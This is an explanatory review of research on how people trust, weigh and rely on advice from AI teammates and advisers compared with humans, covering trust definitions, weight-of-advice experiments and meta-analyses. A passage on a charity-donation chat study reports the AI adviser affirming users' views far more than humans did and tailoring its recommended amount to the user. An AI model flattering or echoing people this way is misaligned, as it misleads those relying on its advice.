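# Trust in AI teammates: when people follow or discount an AI's recommendations, and how other people's approval changes it

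## What trust in an AI teammate means and how it is measured

Researchers who study trust in AI teammates examine how people respond when an AI does part of their group's work or makes a recommendation to the group. They study how much weight people give the AI's contribution, whether people would give more weight to the same contribution from a person, and how colleagues' opinions affect these judgments. The subject draws on organizational psychology, which has studied trust between co-workers for decades, on experiments about advice, and on the study of how people use computers. Each of these fields has its own meaning of "trust". Some studies measure trust through questionnaires and others through choices that the experimenter observes, and the two measures may not agree.

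For the experiment in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine working as the marketing expert in a five-member team at a publishing company, alongside an editor, a designer, a data analyst and a financial adviser. The team was planning a book release and the author's tour. Some weeks into the project, the data analyst left. Some participants read that a new data analyst would take over, while the others read the same description with a "data analyst AI agent" as the replacement.

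In a hypothetical continuation of the experiment's story, the AI agent recommends moving the opening night from a large city to a smaller one where, according to its figures, more tickets will sell. The editor doubts the recommendation, and the marketing expert has to decide whether to back it.

An *AI adviser* gives recommendations that people are free to follow or ignore, as a forecasting program would if the publisher had bought one for the team to consult. An *AI teammate* has its own role in a group whose members depend on one another's work. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes this mutual dependence, along with common goals and distinct responsibilities. Someone who ignores an adviser goes without one forecast, while someone who doubts the AI analyst still has to order posters based on its sales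 figures or redo the analysis. A teammate can also give advice, and much of the evidence about AI teammates comes from experiments on advice alone.

*Reliance* means what a person does with advice, regardless of how much trust they report. In the vote on the opening night, the marketing expert may think highly of the AI agent but still vote against its recommendation because a half-empty hall would be embarrassing. An expert who thinks little of the agent may vote in favour because the deadline is tonight and nobody else has any figures.

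### Trust and trustworthiness

Definitions of trust usually start from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and it holds whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Vulnerability is central to the definition because it implies that the person has something to lose.

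This definition excludes much that looks like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, in which case the employee perceives little risk and needs no trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people who bring bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to bring it.

*Trustworthiness* is a judgement about the other party, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into three parts:

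- **Ability** is the skill that lets the other party perform in some particular domain. A fine technical analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistent selfishness does not count.

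The three can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. Because ability is specific to a domain, Mayer and colleagues argue that asking whether you trust someone requires specifying what you trust them to do. This is also useful with an AI teammate, since the marketing expert might trust the agent to count past ticket sales but not to guess how a provincial audience will receive an author.

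Benevolence is harder to apply to an AI. Mayer and colleagues describe it as an attachment to a particular person, and it is not obvious what would correspond to that in a data-analysis agent. Their definition of trust also assumes that people perceive the other party as acting with a will of its own. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain, and that accurate forecasts change only the farmer's estimate of the risk. One could say the same of an AI that people regard as a forecasting instrument. Georganta and Ulfert nonetheless apply the 1995 definition to both human and AI teammates, which seems reasonable for an agent with a name, a role and a portfolio, but less so for an AI that appears only as a number on a screen.

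Mayer and colleagues add a step between trust and action, in which a person weighs their trust against the risk they perceive in the situation and acts if the trust is greater. They give no common scale for trust and risk, so this is more a way of thinking than a formula. It explains how the same level of trust can produce different behaviour. For example, the expert who accepts the AI agent's choice of poster size may reject its choice of city. The added step also led them to insist that risk-taking be measured as actual behaviour, although a survey can measure willingness to be vulnerable.

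Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Ulfert and colleagues describe nurses working with an AI agent that suggests medication. The nurses could harm a patient by rejecting a correct suggestion, which is *under-reliance*, or by accepting an incorrect one, which is *over-reliance*. Identifying either mistake requires knowing whether the AI was right, as well as what the nurses did.

### Cognitive and affective trust

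Many questionnaires use a different distinction, between cognitive and affective trust, which goes back to McAllister's (1995) *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. *Cognitive trust* rests on judged competence and reliability, and *affective trust* on emotional ties and the belief that the other party cares. McAllister asked 194 managers and professionals to rate their agreement with eleven statements about specific colleagues on a seven-point scale. Six statements concerned cognitive trust, for example that the colleague's track record gives no reason to doubt their competence. Five concerned affective trust, for example that both people would feel a loss if one of them moved to another post.

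The division between cognitive and affective trust is useful for research on AI because a person can find a machine competent without feeling anything for it. But the scales do not separate the two cleanly. In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) asked 31 specialists to classify each statement on the scales as cognitive, affective or neither. The specialists' ratings matched the label 74 per cent of the time for cognitive statements but only 43 per cent of the time for affective ones. Legood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which the two scores correlated at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They conclude that "affective" trust, as researchers usually measure it, is largely a judgement about the relationship.

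Georganta and Ulfert used three of McAllister's affective statements in their work on AI teammates, including one about talking freely about one's difficulties and knowing that the others will want to listen. About two thirds of Legood's specialists had placed the original version of that statement in neither category. A low score from someone with an AI teammate could reflect a lack of warmth or a sensible doubt that software wants to listen.

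Georganta and Ulfert measured behaviour separately, by asking participants how the team should handle two situations. In one, the team had to distribute tasks. Leaving this to a supervisor counted as low trust, letting each member choose counted as medium, and deciding together counted as high. Participants were choosing for an imagined team, with no consequences, and Georganta and Ulfert describe the choices as intentions. Because the choices concern how to run a team, they do not show whether anyone would accept a particular recommendation from the AI.

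Asking people to report their own behaviour does not solve the problem. McAllister asked managers how closely they monitored their colleagues and protected themselves against them, but dropped the measure because the answers were statistically indistinguishable from low cognitive trust. Evidence about reliance has to come from watching people use advice. The next section covers how much stated trust and behaviour differ.

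### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard method for studying how people use advice, called the judge-advisor system. The participant is the "judge", who makes the decision. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives an example with human advisers. Thirty students answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events.

1. The student gave a first answer. To the question of when the Suez Canal opened, it might be 1905.
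2. After all fifteen questions the computer showed each one again, with the student's own answer and an answer from an adviser, say 1830. The adviser was another student, whose answer the computer had drawn at random from a pool of fifty.
3. The student gave a final answer, which could be the old one, the adviser's, or anything else.

The students never saw the correct dates, but they earned a small bonus for each final answer whose error was smaller than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. Researchers can replace the adviser with an AI without changing anything else. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) counts advice from an algorithm as part of the same design.

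The first answer is what makes the method work. If a person and an AI both end up at 140, the person may have followed the AI or may have thought 140 all along. With the first answer on record, an experimenter can calculate how far the advice moved the person. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

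weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the marketing expert first expects the opening night to sell 100 tickets, the AI agent estimates 140, and the expert settles on 112. The expert's estimate moved 12 tickets toward the AI's, out of a gap of 40, so the weight of advice is 12/40, or 0.30. The table shows the weight of advice for other final estimates.

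| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Ignored the advice |
| 112 | 0.30 | Moved a little under a third of the way |
| 120 | 0.50 | Split the difference |
| 140 | 1 | Adopted the advice |
| 96 | −0.10 | Moved away from the advice |
| 150 | 1.25 | Went past the advice |

The weights in the last two rows fall outside the range of 0 to 1, where a share of a distance should lie. Worse, if the AI agent had also said 100, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined. Such agreement may well make the expert more confident, but the measure can't capture that. When the advice is close to the expert's first estimate, a small change can produce a large weight. If the advice is 102 and the expert ends at 104, a change of four tickets gives a weight of 2.

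Such cases are uncommon. In Yaniv's first study, the final answer fell between the first estimate and the advice more than 95 per cent of the time. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, applied the formula to a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimated unusual quantities, such as how far a cow walks in a day, and could ask for help. They excluded three of the 147 pieces of advice because these matched the contestant's first estimate exactly. They also set the four weights below 0 to 0 and the six above 1 to 1. This is sensible, but it erases the difference between a person who ignores advice and one who moves away from it.

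A mean weight can hide differences in how people respond to advice. If three people in ten adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it, the mean weight is 0.30, the same as if all ten had moved 30 per cent of the way towards it. Real data often cluster like this. In the game show, 22 per cent of the weights were 1, 12 per cent were 0, and another 22 per cent lay near the middle. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore models advice-taking in two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or chooses to compromise, and a person who compromises then decides how far to move. An AI label might affect either stage, and the mean weight alone would not show which.

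### Reading the number

A weight of 0.30 on an AI's advice is close to what people give one another's advice. Yaniv's students gave their fellow students a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below one half. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 sets of data and found average weights of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. So a low weight on an AI's advice cannot be attributed to distrust of AI without comparing it with the weight people give the same advice from a human. The advice has to be the same because its distance from a person's own answer can change the weight. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own answer and 0.17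 to advice far from it.

There is also no single correct weight. Weighting both answers equally is a good policy when judge and adviser are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the answers 1905 and 1830 are wrong by 36 and 39 years, but their average is wrong by only a year and a half. The best weight is higher if the adviser is much more accurate than the judge, as an AI may be, and lower if the advice is bad. Yaniv's studies illustrate that the weight people give advice is a poor measure of how much they benefit from it. In the first, the mean weight was 0.27 and the average error fell from 56 years to 45. In the third, the computer generated advice by adding years to the student's own answer or subtracting them, so half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The students gave this advice roughly the same weight, but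 their error barely changed.

Many decisions are a choice between two options, such as which city gets the opening night or whether a scan shows a tumour, so researchers can't measure how far a person moved towards the advice. Instead they use the *rate of switching*, which is how often the person changed to the adviser's choice in trials where their first choice differed from it. If the marketing expert disagrees with the AI agent on 40 such decisions and switches on 12, the rate is 30 per cent. Researchers exclude trials where the two agreed from the start, because including them would make an adviser who happens to think like the person appear very persuasive.

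The yes/no version is cruder, because a person who wavers but does not switch counts as unmoved. But when there are only two options, it shows whether each response to a disagreement was a mistake, because exactly one of the person and the AI is right. Switching from the right answer to the AI's wrong one is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right is under-reliance.

### What other people add

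In the standard experiment, the judge considers the advice alone, but the marketing expert is in a room with other people, and what they say may matter as much as the AI agent's figures. *Social validation* is other people's support for a recommendation, and researchers use the term in two senses.

Team members can validate an AI agent's contribution by endorsing it or by confirming its content. Endorsement means vouching for the agent or agreeing with its conclusion. For example, the financial adviser might tell the team that the agent has been good so far and that it makes sense to go along with it. Confirmation means checking a piece of information against one's own knowledge. The adviser could use last year's accounts to confirm that a similar event in the smaller city sold out. Endorsement can pass from person to person without anyone checking anything, but confirmation requires that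 somebody else already knows the fact. This is a problem when only the AI has the fact, as can happen in a hidden-profile task, where members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

The theory of trust between people already includes endorsement by others. Mayer and colleagues list credible reports from third parties among the grounds for judging someone's integrity, and they expect such reports to matter most early on, when people have little direct experience of each other. Two of McAllister's six statements for measuring cognitive trust concern whether other people at work trust the colleague. So if an experimenter tells participants that their colleagues approve of an AI and then measures cognitive trust with those statements, the score may rise simply because participants are repeating what they were told.

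People may follow an endorsement for different reasons. In a classic experiment from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Only one member of each group was a real participant. The rest were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant answered. People judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but participants in the groups gave the majority's wrong answer a little over a third of the time. About a quarter of them never did. Some said afterwards that they had come to think the majority must be right, while others said they had known better but had not wanted to stand out.

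Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two motives in 1955. *Informational influence* is following others because their view is evidence about what is true. *Normative influence* is following them to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Asch's lines were easy to judge, so participants had unusually little to learn from the majority. Ticket sales in an unfamiliar city are harder to judge, and a marketing expert who defers to three colleagues about them may be reasoning well, provided that the three did not all get their opinion from the same AI agent. Comparing public and private answers helps to separate the motives. When Asch let participants write their answers down instead of announcing them, conformity fell sharply. Similarly, a colleague who backs the AI agent's choice in a show of hands but drops it in a secret ballot was probably responding to normative influence.

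## Whether the same advice counts for less when it comes from an AI

People discount advice from almost anyone, and an AI label may make them discount it more or less. Bailey and colleagues analyzed 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people to find what changes the weight people give to advice. The factors they tested included the age and sex of the people receiving the advice and how individualistic their country was. Only information about the adviser that hinted at the quality of the advice independently predicted the overall weight. An AI label is a hint of this kind. People will probably take "an algorithm estimated this" as a recommendation if they think computers are good at the task, and as a warning if they think computers are bad at it. If so, there is no reason to expect one general reaction to AI advice.

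People still make less use of good advice than they could, even when they have plenty of it, according to a study led by University of Milano-Bicocca researchers and summarised in the university's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026).

### Heeding advice and moving towards it

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AI label affects whether people use advice, or how much they change their answers when they do. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) each answered one of four sets of 32 questions. Depending on the set, they chose which of two periods a painting came from, chose which of two American cities a photograph was taken in, decided whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or guessed from census details whether somebody earned at least $50,000 a year.

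Participants answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw advice on the same scale and answered again, with a bonus for doing well. Some saw a small picture of a person beside the advice and others a picture of a computer. Both groups got the same advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. The researchers shifted these averages at random on half of the questions and told everybody that the source was right 80 per cent of the time.

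The table shows how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice and which source they generally thought was better at the task.

| Task | Believed to be better at it | Changed answer, human label | Changed answer, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Identify a city | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Spot sarcasm | Humans | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guess an income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

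Each time, people changed their answers about six percentage points more often when the advice was labelled as coming from the source they thought was better. When they did change an answer, the label made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage model, similar to Himmelstein and Budescu's, in which the source of the advice affects whether a person uses it ("activation") but not how far they then move ("integration"). Using the advice more often helped when the advice was good. On the paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points under the AI label and by 7.1 under the human one.

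In a model of individual beliefs, the odds that a person would respond to advice rose by about 28 per cent for each standard deviation by which they favoured the kind of adviser they had, human or AI. This belief had no measurable effect on how much they then changed their judgement.

The model has some weak points. The researchers asked about beliefs only after the questions, although a check on some of the participants found no systematic change. When they told new groups that the advice was 65 or 95 per cent accurate, the effect of belief disappeared in one group and was negative in the other, so a stated accuracy may override what people assume about AI. The finding about the second stage is less secure than the one about the first. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the labels influenced who responded, and the people who responded to a computer may differ from those who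 responded to a person. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 paper on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, re-plots the same data without dividing it into stages. The results for the two labels look much alike there, though a gap of six points may well be too small to see in such a plot.

It is useful to separate whether people act on advice from how far they follow it, even without a human adviser for comparison. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight on an AI's recommendation was 0.41 for all investors and 0.51 for those who revised their portfolio at all. The means differ because 77 investors changed nothing. Judging by the two means, they were about a fifth of the sample. A designer who wanted people to use the advice more would need to know whether to focus on those 77 or on the investors who followed it only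 partway.

### One piece of advice under two labels

Suppose the publisher is deciding whether to replace its human data analyst with an AI. It could ask whether the team would give less weight to a forecast of 140 tickets because it came from an AI. It could also ask whether the team would make different decisions with an AI analyst than with a human one. The answers could differ, because an AI analyst might forecast 160 tickets where the human would have forecast 120, explain itself at greater length, or agree more readily with what the editor already thinks.

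In the strict sense, *algorithm aversion* and *algorithm appreciation* refer only to the effect of labelling advice as coming from an AI or a human. To measure this effect, experimenters give all participants the same advice but attribute it to an AI for some and to a human for others. People and AIs seldom give the same answers independently. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), for example, reports only a low correlation between human and AI judgements in its experiment. Keeping the advice constant therefore usually means deceiving some participants about its source, though researchers can instead select human advisers who happen to agree with the AI.

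For a long time, many researchers assumed that people were averse to advice from algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described clinical experts' scepticism when they learned that simple formulas could out-predict them, and similar anecdotes circulated for decades. A much-cited 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues seemed to confirm these anecdotes, but the aversion it found was among people who had just watched an algorithm make mistakes, which a later section covers. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that participants in that paper who had not seen the mistakes chose the algorithm's answer more often than their own or another person's.

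Logg and colleagues tested this directly by showing 202 people a photograph of a person and asking them to estimate the person's weight, with a chance of a $10 bonus for accuracy. Everyone then read that an estimate from an earlier study was 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. One group read that this was the average estimate of past participants, and the other that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm, and both groups had read that the number came from other participants. The mean weight of advice was 0.30 in the group told about the average and 0.45 in the group told about the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (*d* = 0.42). By the usual rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

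The result held when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs and when 286 people predicted how attractive somebody would find a potential partner. The second result is surprising because one might expect a machine's opinion about romantic taste to count for little. When Logg and colleagues described that experiment to researchers in the field and asked them to predict the outcome, the researchers predicted aversion to the machine's advice.

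People's preference for the algorithm's advice weakened in two situations. In the first, they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. This fits the general tendency to overvalue one's own opinion, and it may explain why managers who see staff override a forecasting program conclude that people dislike algorithms. In the second, 70 national security professionals who make forecasts as part of their work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

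Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked whether task difficulty matters. In three experiments with 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then received advice said to come either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. The crowd is a demanding comparison because averages of many guesses tend to be accurate and people give them more weight than a single stranger's guess.

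In the first experiment, where all the advice was correct, people gave it about 0.11 more weight on easy photographs when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The gap was 0.04 larger on hard photographs. In the second, each person received advice from both sources, and the preference for the algorithm came entirely from the hard photographs. Bogert and colleagues call the effect of difficulty on this preference substantial. It was consistent, at 0.035 to 0.038 in all three experiments, but several times smaller than the extra weight people gave to advice from either source on hard photographs. Other researchers had found that difficulty did not affect the preference for algorithms, or that it reduced it.

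In the third experiment, half of the advice was deliberately set to double the true number. People noticed, and cut the weight they gave the crowd's advice by 0.11 and the algorithm's by a little over 0.14. People seem to give algorithms more credit at first and to withdraw more of it when a particular answer looks implausible.

### When the person advised is an expert

Most of these experiments tested ordinary people on tasks they did not care about. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each accompanied by a short case history and a piece of advice. The advice was accurate for six of the X-rays and deliberately wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that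 it came from an experienced radiologist.

The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI. The other physicians, who have less training in reading X-rays, showed no clear difference. The label did not detectably affect the accuracy of the final diagnosis in either group, but the quality of the advice affected it a great deal. Radiologists did about 40 per cent better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38 per cent better. Twenty-eight per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the others gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

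The radiologists rated AI advice lower, but this evidently did not keep them from being misled by it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought. Because the physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray and never recorded an initial diagnosis, the study also cannot show how much the advice changed their judgment.

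Vodrahalli and colleagues did record first answers when they ran their experiment with 37 dermatologists. The dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, and the advice came from a real AI model that was right 83 per cent of the time. They changed their answer in 29.7 per cent of cases when they thought the advice came from an AI and in 29.8 per cent when they thought it came from a human. Those with more years of practice changed their answers less often under either label. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, together with the X-ray study, it suggests that among clinicians the label matters less than experience and the advice itself. Neither experiment used a human adviser whom the clinicians knew, and a trusted colleague's name might influence them far more than the word "radiologist".

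Lay people may prefer algorithms partly because machines seem more certain. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person and a machine pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same statistical rules generated the behaviour of both, including their mistakes and response times, but participants judged the machine to be more confident. The illusion shrank when the task was to categorise emotions, and an experiment that changed people's beliefs about the agents' ability showed that those beliefs caused it. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants were more likely to respond to confident advice than to hesitant advice. An AI label might therefore give advice more weight partly by making it seem surer than it is, though this is an inference from two separate sets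 of experiments.

### What three meta-analyses found

By 2025 there were enough experiments for researchers to pool them. The pooled results appear to conflict, largely because each group of researchers counted different things as aversion.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they both see it as more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task needs to be tailored to the individual. People favoured AI by *d* = 0.27 when both conditions held, and favoured humans by *d* = 0.50 when at least one did not.

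According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, a group of coders, not the participants in the original studies, rated how capable AI would seem in each context and how much personal treatment the task called for. Predicting sales is one of the contexts in which people favoured AI, so conditions are fairly favourable for the publisher's AI analyst. Because nobody assigned the two conditions at random, contexts that differ in perceived capability may also differ in many other ways.

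The supplement to the meta-analysis gives results for each combination of the two conditions. The results shown here exclude eight outlying effect sizes. The last column gives an 80 per cent prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in about eight out of ten comparable new studies.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average *d* (positive favours AI) | Prediction interval |
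|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four intervals include zero. A new study in the most favourable combination could easily find mild aversion, and one in the least favourable could find no aversion. Qin and colleagues also classified tasks as analytical or emotional, a distinction commonly thought to affect where people accept machines, but it did not predict appreciation.

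Jin, Yang and colleagues, in *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, divided the evidence by what participants had to do. People generally preferred a human's recommendation when they had to decide whether to accept it, but their ratings did not differ significantly when they only evaluated what a human or an AI had produced. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly if they do not have to follow it. The preference for humans when making decisions was weaker when the matter felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

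When people only rate a text, a lower score for AI work may come from favoring human work rather than marking AI work down. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of persuasive writing, found that people rated a text higher when they knew it was human work, but knowing that an AI was involved did not change their ratings. A simple comparison of human with AI would show the same gap whichever bias caused it.

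*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reports the smallest average difference. It pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 people and found that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human equivalent (*d* = −0.15), a reluctance it describes as small and decreasing. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a similar average of −0.21 in two decades of experiments on consumers. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and came close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when people were judging performance or competence. However, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) still reports that customers tend to react more negatively to automated service agents than to human ones.

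### How the three fit together

An average over all tasks hides the difference that Qin and colleagues found between favourable and unfavourable conditions. If studies were split equally between the two, their effects of 0.27 and −0.50 would average about −0.12. If two thirds of the studies were in the unfavourable conditions, the average would be −0.24. The overall figures of −0.15 and −0.21 lie between these. A small average can therefore occur even when people care a good deal whether advice comes from an AI, if their preferences run in opposite directions on different tasks. Li and colleagues' own effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and a quarter of them favoured AI by at least 0.26.

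The requirement to act seems to matter mostly because the decisions people act on are usually personal. Someone who adopts a health plan has to live with it, and it should suit them in particular, so Qin and colleagues would expect them to prefer a human's advice. The people guessing the size of a crowd in a photograph also had to act, since they committed to an answer for money, but nothing personal depended on it, and they leaned towards the algorithm. This reading agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that the preference for humans fades as a decision becomes more remote.

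All three meta-analyses also cover much more than advice. Qin and colleagues included experiments on job interviews, self-driving cars and restaurant service. In slightly more than half of Li and colleagues' effect sizes, the AI acted with little or no human involvement. After controlling for the other characteristics in the model, people's acceptance of this was 0.335 lower than their acceptance of non-binding advice. A difference that large would put the average effect for AI advisers alone near zero. This is a rough estimate that Li and colleagues do not report, but it suggests that headline figures for "AI aversion" overstate people's reluctance to take an AI's advice.

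The meta-analyses disagree about whether people are harsher on AI in their behaviour than in their opinions. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, as one would expect from Jin and colleagues' distinction. Li and colleagues found effects of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, a difference well within chance. However, they counted stated intentions as behaviour, though people who say they would follow an AI's advice may not do so, and only seven of their 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings. Zehnle and colleagues also have limited evidence on behaviour, since their *Descriptive Statistics* classify only 131 of the 440 effects as behavioural.

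Another problem is that the articles Qin and colleagues list all date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. If perceived capability drives appreciation, tasks will have moved from the framework's unfavourable conditions to its favourable one as AI improved and people noticed. The old ratings of individual tasks could therefore be out of date even if the framework is right. Li and colleagues and Zehnle and colleagues both report a decline in aversion, which is consistent with this, but neither paper shows that growing belief in AI's ability caused it.

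### When humans and AIs give advice of their own

Recent experiments let the AI and the human each give their own advice instead of assigning both the same words. This is closer to everyday life, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) revised their forecasts after a recommendation from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. Estimated across all participants, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the company's AI and 0.55 to both the personal AI and the human. Each estimate has an uncertainty range more than 0.3 wide, so the higher figure for the company's AI could be chance. By the usual formula for the weight of advice, the weights were 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. These results give little evidence that people weigh a human's advice differently from an AI's.

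Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied whole conversations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. Those with an adviser stated a non-binding amount before the discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers, and nobody was misled about whom they were talking to.

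Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 versus 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 7, *d* = 0.92). They also found it more rational and more convincing, by about the same margin.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. It was more likely to give facts about the charity, name an amount and justify it. It also agreed with people more. According to an AI model that classified the transcripts, 87 per cent of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47 per cent of the humans. Participants noticed the agreement and did not seem to mind it. Those who found their adviser more agreeable, whether human or AI, also found that adviser less manipulative.

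People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The amount people had planned to give before the chat very strongly predicted what they gave after it.

### Ratings and behaviour

In both the X-ray study and the donation experiment, what people said about an AI didn't match what they did. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but diagnosed just as they would have with human advice. People deciding on a donation rated the AI much higher, but gave about as much as those who had talked to a human. The ratings alone would have suggested that the radiologists would rely too little on the AI and the donors would rely on it heavily, but neither pattern appeared in their decisions.

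Trust ratings and decisions can differ because a rating describes the adviser, while a decision also depends on the person's own opinion and on what the advice was. An adviser who praises a plan the person already had may earn a high rating without changing the person's decision. In the donation experiment, people's trust in the AI was only weakly correlated with how much they felt it had changed their mind (0.17, compared with 0.42 for human advisers). Both correlations are between two ratings and don't measure what people decided. The difference between them is also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons that Maier and colleagues made.

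The donation experiment does not rule out an effect of AI advice, including a harmful one. Calculating from the published averages and test results, I estimate that the AI could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10, a third of what people gave alone, or raised it by about £1, compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues found that the data fit the idea of no effect only 2.4 times better than the idea of some effect when they compared AI advice with none, which they call weak evidence. The ratio was 5.2 to 1 for AI against human advice, so the experiment gives firmer support to the view that it made little difference which adviser people had.

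The two groups may have given similar amounts because they received similar advice. When the AI suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70, and the human advisers' suggestions averaged £35.90. Even if every participant had followed the advice exactly, the two groups would have given almost the same amount. The experiment therefore can't show whether people rely equally on humans and AIs. Averages can also hide opposite effects, with advice persuading some people to give more and reassuring others that they could give less.

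The AI's advice also depended on the person receiving it. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it recommended giving little more than a third of that, a difference Maier and colleagues attribute to the model accommodating the user's point of view. In a standard judge-advisor experiment, the advice exists before the judge speaks. A chatbot that has already heard what somebody wants to do may repeat part of their own opinion back to them, and a person who then gives that advice a high weight is partly agreeing with themselves.

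The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of the AI label itself. The AI and human advisers differed in the length, content and agreeableness of their advice as well as in name, and only 64 per cent of the people with a human adviser believed that it was human, though the main results stayed the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did. The decision was about generosity, where there is no correct answer and most people have some idea of what they want to do, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an adviser has evidence that the other person lacks. In another experiment, described in a later section, AI advisers persuaded people more than human ones did.

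## How people treat AI teammates compared with human teammates

People could ignore most of the advice in the previous section without further consequences. Members of a team share a goal and depend on one another's work, so a teammate's mistake can harm them more than bad advice would.

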